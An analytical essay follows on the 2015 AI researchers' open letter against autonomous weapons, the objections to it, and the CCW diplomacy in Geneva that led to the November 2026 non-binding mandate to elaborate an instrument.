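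Walsh said the organisers had avoided a precise definition of autonomy to leave room for the bargaining "that inevitably takes place at the last minute" in diplomacy. He admitted that even existing "fire and forget" missiles sound a lot like autonomy. The vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures, because people with different ideas of what to ban could all support it. Sharkey could sign it without contradicting himself, since a ban on offensive autonomous weapons would cover most of what he was campaigning against.

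### How the Campaign used the letter

The Campaign welcomed the letter on the day it was presented and linked it to 13 November, when the states in the CCW would decide by consensus whether to continue their talks on autonomous weapons. The British NGO Article 36 reported the news in a post, *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned*, and likewise added that "States must act". The Campaign also tried to correct the slant of the coverage by naming ten female signatories, among them Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Francesca Rossi, then president of the organisation behind the Buenos Aires conference.

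To document the publicity, Pattillo listed 1,821 articles from 10 July to 25 August in about forty languages, including 594 in English, 326 in Spanish, 180 in French, 152 in Russian and 123 in Chinese. Much of the coverage cited the Campaign and its members.

The total overstates how many journalists looked into the subject. Many entries are reprints of AP and AFP agency stories, and dozens come from local American television stations that carried the same CNN report. A few articles date from 24 July, before the letter's release, and only announce that Hawking would answer questions on Reddit. The total is still impressive as a measure of how many readers could have come across the letter, because reprints count towards that as much as original reporting does.

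In Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), Peter Asaro, who co-founded ICRAC with Sharkey, started from the letter and added arguments it had left out. He raised concerns about civilians, proportionate force and accountability, and asked what human life is worth if machines decide who dies. He compared the letter to the appeal against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued ten years after Hiroshima. Those scientists had also known more than most people about the weapons they feared. Asaro welcomed the new support, but wrote that the Campaign, by then a coalition of 54 NGOs from 25 countries, still had to persuade the states in the CCW.

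### Objections to the letter

Critics replied within days. The journalist Evan Ackerman argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that no ban would stop people from building autonomous weapons, because the technology was too easy to obtain. Walsh answered such doubts by pointing to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. He said that because of the ban, no arms company sells them. The precedent shows that states can outlaw a weapon before armies adopt it, but it is a weaker guide to what they will do about autonomous weapons, which promise far greater military advantages than blinding lasers.

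A related worry was that terrorist groups such as ISIS, or states such as North Korea, would ignore a treaty. Mark Gubrud of the University of North Carolina, who had signed the letter, dismissed this as "James Bond cartoon fantasies" and said that the real danger was a stockpile held by the great powers. His reply seems inconsistent with the letter, which gives so much space to terrorists and warlords. But the two are compatible if small groups mostly get their weapons from stocks that states have produced, as they do with Kalashnikovs. A treaty that kept the major powers from mass production would then also reduce the supply to the black market. It would do less to stop a group that builds its own weapons from commercial drones.

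Several Chinese newspaper headlines on Pattillo's list cite an expert who thought a ban on AI weapons research would be unfair because the West was too far ahead. Others report Western fears that China would win the arms race. If each side suspects that a ban would favour the other, a treaty by consensus will be hard to reach.

Sean Welsh, who declined to sign, made a different complaint in The Conversation. He took the letter to mean that researchers should keep their hands clean by withdrawing from military AI. He thought it was far too late for that because Alan Turing had done codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and "if military applications 'tarnish' a field, then AI was born tarnished". Welsh listed the problems that the letter left out, such as distinction and accountability, and argued that AI researchers were the best people to work on them. He said they should find out by experiment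 which military tasks a machine can perform ethically, and governments should base policy on the results.

The organisers did not want researchers to abandon military work altogether. The letter says that AI can make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, and the researchers who spoke to *Communications of the ACM* gave the examples of robots that clear mines and software that translates between soldiers and local people. Walsh added that AI could help to identify targets while a person made the final decision to fire. He thought this could prevent disasters like the one in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. Arkin cites the incident in favour of autonomous weapons, but it supports Walsh's proposal at least as well, since better information might have been enough to stop the crew from firing.

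Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied jointly to Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum on 3 August. Ackerman had suggested, much as Arkin does, that armed robots might behave more ethically than soldiers. The three answered that people who expect trained soldiers to break the laws of war cannot also expect dictators and terrorists to deploy only law-abiding robots. This is a good reply to anyone who would let the technology spread freely, but it does not rule out the moratorium that Arkin proposed.

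### What the signatories had promised

People who signed in 2015 asked governments for a treaty but promised nothing about their own work. Russell told Communications of the ACM that it could be "morally consistent" to develop AI weapons while arguing for a ban, for example to defend one's country against an enemy who had attacked with them first and in greater numbers.

A follow-up letter in August 2017 did not go any further. This time the signatories were founders of AI and robotics companies, among them Musk, Hassabis and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In FLI's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they offered the CCW technical advice and begged its member states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the word "ban", but the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for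 a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) points out that the press release did.

FLI first asked for a personal commitment in July 2018, when it published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis signed that too. A month earlier, Google had published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, meaning technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

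In February 2025 Google removed this commitment. Hassabis, who by then led Google's main AI research, defended the new principles in a post he wrote with another Google executive, James Manyika. They pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on goals that included national security.

The 2015 letter contained no promises for Hassabis to break, and Google's removal of its weapons rule did not by itself break the 2018 pledge. The rule had covered weapons in general, while the pledge covers only lethal autonomous ones, so Google could sell the Pentagon a great deal of military software without breaking the pledge. But Hassabis's reasoning in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the 2015 letter. He had signed a warning that once one major power pushed ahead, the others would follow, and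 ten years later he cited competition between countries as a reason for companies to help their governments. Only a treaty that also bound the competitors would have removed that reason, and the signatories had left the negotiation of one to diplomats.

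## Sharkey and the Campaign at the UN talks in Geneva

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a year when the 2015 letter came out. They meet under the CCW, and any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Sharkey, ICRAC and the Campaign could argue their case there but had no say in the outcome. On 21 November 2026, after twelve years of talks, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding.

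### How the CCW makes decisions

The treaty's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". It is a framework, and the actual rules are in five protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. The last protocol to ban a weapon was the one on blinding lasers in 1995. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.)

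Campaigners want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, which would require the members to agree at several stages. The members meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. At these meetings they set the GGE's mandate, which determines how long it may meet and what it should produce. Although it is called a group of experts, the GGE consists mainly of government delegations, which must agree on its report. The members then decide whether to negotiate a protocol and, after the negotiations, whether to adopt it.

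The member states take all these decisions by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that any deal was therefore likely to rest on "a low common denominator". A state that opposes a treaty can accept talks with a vague mandate and object at the end, without having to persuade anyone. Defenders of the rule usually argue that a weapons treaty achieves little without the states that have the weapons, and that those states might stay away from talks in which a majority could outvote them.

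Non-member states, UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered NGOs may attend as observers. An expert such as Sharkey can speak on a panel if the chair invites him, read out a statement, submit a working paper and brief delegates between sessions. Only members can vote or object to a decision. They rarely vote in the CCW, so the power to object matters more.

Observers also depend on the members' willingness to meet in the open. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the opening session of the November 2026 conference over the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week. Delegates argued over the crucial text in private. The *Guardian* reported that several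 non-member states could not take part either, and that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest on the last day, according to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

### The meetings before the letter

In November 2013 the members agreed to hold a first, informal meeting of experts, which France chaired in May 2014. Sharkey debated Arkin there. The Campaign wanted a treaty banning the weapons, and by its count five states had called for one by the end of the week: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. None of them was a leading developer of military robots. In November 2014 the members agreed to a second week of informal, non-binding talks.

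Stuart Russell, who had the idea for the open letter, spoke as an invited expert at the second meeting, in April 2015. At that meeting, the United States, Britain and Israel suggested that a treaty was unnecessary because they already checked whether new weapons complied with the law. On 4 May, twelve weeks before the letter came out, Sharkey's organisation, ICRAC, released an interview with Russell in the last episode of a podcast series called "CCW Special". The talks may have helped to prompt the letter.

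### Whether the letter changed any decision

The Campaign used the letter to press for action at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015. The members responded by agreeing to a third informal week, in April 2016. They had made much the same decision a year earlier, before the letter was published. The only advance was that the experts could now recommend further work to the review conference due in December 2016. They recommended a formal group, and the review conference created one, the GGE.

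The letter may have had some influence, but the timing is weak evidence of it. Moving from informal talks to a formal group is an ordinary step in the CCW, and the review conference was due regardless of what AI researchers did. No major military power came to support a ban. The Campaign's count of states calling for one rose from five in May 2014 to 19 by December 2016, but the rise had begun before the letter, and most of the new supporters were Latin American and African governments, not the states building the weapons.

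The letter brought the talks a great deal of attention, but there is no good evidence that it changed a mandate. Government papers from the autumn of 2015 might provide some, for example if a foreign ministry cited the letter in its instructions to its delegation.

Attention did not solve the practical problems either. The GGE was due to meet for the first time in August 2017, but the session was cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions. FLI released the company founders' letter on the day the session should have opened. The group first met in November.

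### What Sharkey asked for in 2018 and 2023

By April 2018 Sharkey was asking for something more specific than a ban. He wanted states to adopt standards for the human control of weapons strict enough that merely approving a computer's choice would not count. On 10 April he spoke briefly to the GGE as chair of "an academic NGO", and ICRAC posted his working paper on human control the same day. On 11 April he told the delegates that ICRAC was "very pleased" with the morning's session, because states were beginning to consider policies on human control.

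States discussed human control but did not adopt these standards. That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to guarantee meaningful human control, and Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed it. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. They agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, which is close to what Sharkey had long argued about accountability, but they did not define how much control a person must have. The December 2021 review conference also ended without a mandate to negotiate.

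Sharkey told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that the Campaign had been going for ten years at the United Nations and that it was "very depressing". But he thought the Campaign had changed how people talked. Since the press had picked up on it, he said, everybody who built an autonomous weapons platform promised that "of course it will have human control". The exception, he said, was Russia, where the arms maker Kalashnikov had for years been openly testing a system that learned to recognise targets and fired directly on them.

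Richard Moyes, who was then coordinating Stop Killer Robots, gave the peers a more detailed list of demands. He wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that kept them controllable, such as limits on how long and over what area they operate. Diplomats call this combination "prohibitions and restrictions". It is less than the complete ban the Campaign's founders demanded in 2013, though Moyes also applies it to a wider range of weapons.

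In December 2023 the committee urged the British government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and take a lead in international work on them. The government declined to adopt a definition.

### Growing support for a treaty

Sharkey's evidence came a few months before the talks sped up. In November 2023, 164 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which debates disarmament, voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The same month, the CCW's members told the GGE to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying what kind of instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Dutch chair then wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session, and that in September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on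 that basis. A year later, more than 70 countries were ready to do so.

The GGE finished this work on 5 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News. This was progress after years of dispute about the definition, though the text is not binding.

By then the Red Cross had published a working paper, ICRC (2026), on what a legally binding instrument should contain. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had also jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines autonomously targeting people. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) quotes their statement. Sharkey had been making that moral argument for more than a decade.

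In October, 163 states backed a new General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is one fewer than in the First Committee in 2023, so a majority this large is not new. Such a vote puts political pressure on the CCW but cannot override an objection there.

Support for a binding treaty is harder to measure. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland asked for a group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and then deliver a draft protocol, according to another *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Halfway through the November conference, the Campaign published a higher figure in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) likewise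 says that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiations.

Not all of that support was firm. France and Germany had joined the Irish call for a negotiating mandate, but the *Guardian*'s report on the end of the conference lists both among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have been willing to negotiate but not to accept whatever a majority wanted.

### Why some states object

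According to *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (Foulkes, 2026), the United States, Russia and Israel were the main opponents of legally binding controls going into the conference. Opponents' main legal argument is that international humanitarian law is already sufficient. It applies to every weapon, so a commander who launches an autonomous one must already spare civilians and avoid excessive harm. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat the existing rules or forbid weapons that could comply with them.

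The American government largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, which allows a weapon to pick its own targets if a commander has judged beforehand that the situation is suitable. Arkin's case for autonomous weapons depends on something like this position. The weakness of this approach is that states would judge their own compliance, and they disagree about what existing law requires of a person who relies on a machine.

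Russia has also long argued that existing law is adequate and a new treaty premature. In November its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations, which explains the refusal but does not justify it. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the Americans wanted a statement everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny found no Russian response in that report. Campaigners suspect that both countries, as military powers, simply want to be free to develop the weapons.

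China is an exception to this pattern, since the *Guardian* counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were at least willing to consider one. The *Guardian* also included Ukraine, which is using drones in its war.

### How the wording weakened overnight

At the start of the week, a clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year. On 18 November the Red Cross warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control, in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that by Friday evening the talks had run past their deadline and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

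The table follows Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies and Rauf confirm the main changes.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
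| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

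The members adopted the final version shortly before five in the morning. Most of the concessions came from the pro-treaty majority, which was trying to win over Russia and the United States. By two o'clock the majority had given up the commitment to a binding outcome, but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the second phrase comes almost directly from the convention's title.

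The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the loss of "legally binding". In 2009 the General Assembly called a conference to "elaborate a legally binding instrument" on the arms trade, and the Arms Trade Treaty was the result. The word "elaborate" did no harm there because the mandate also required the document to be legally binding, which the CCW's new mandate does not.

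### A treaty in the CCW or outside it

The officials in charge were hopeful. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the next two years should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. This is essentially the Campaign's two-part approach. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as disappointing, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

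This argument has some merit. Since 2023 the GGE had been allowed to write only "elements of an instrument". Now it has to write the instrument itself by a set date, and nothing in the mandate prevents that instrument from becoming a protocol. But Russia or the United States can still refuse at the end, and neither has indicated that it would accept in 2028 what it resisted in 2026.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now seek rules elsewhere. Deen quotes Rauf, who more cautiously predicts that the states most committed to a treaty will leave only if the CCW stays blocked and they have the political will.

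They would have precedents. Governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside it, and did the same for cluster munitions in the Oslo Process. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She dismissed an American proposal to spend five years sorting out a mandate. Her estimate is realistic, since the Oslo Process took about that long from its first conference in February 2007 to an agreed text in May 2008.

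The General Assembly is another possibility. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

A treaty made by either route would bind only the states that joined it. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have stayed out of the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties still made the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might do the same. But mines and cluster bombs were old weapons that were becoming less useful to many armies, while autonomy is becoming more useful every year, so a ban without the leading military powers would have less effect on the arms race that the 2015 letter was meant to prevent.

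Moving the talks to another venue would not by itself broaden their scope either. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP before the conference that its agenda was "very narrow", because it left out the AI that armies already use to generate targets, as American forces did in Iran. Sharkey's 2018 standards applied to such systems too. A treaty that covered only weapons that fire without a human decision would not restrict those systems, and their users could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.
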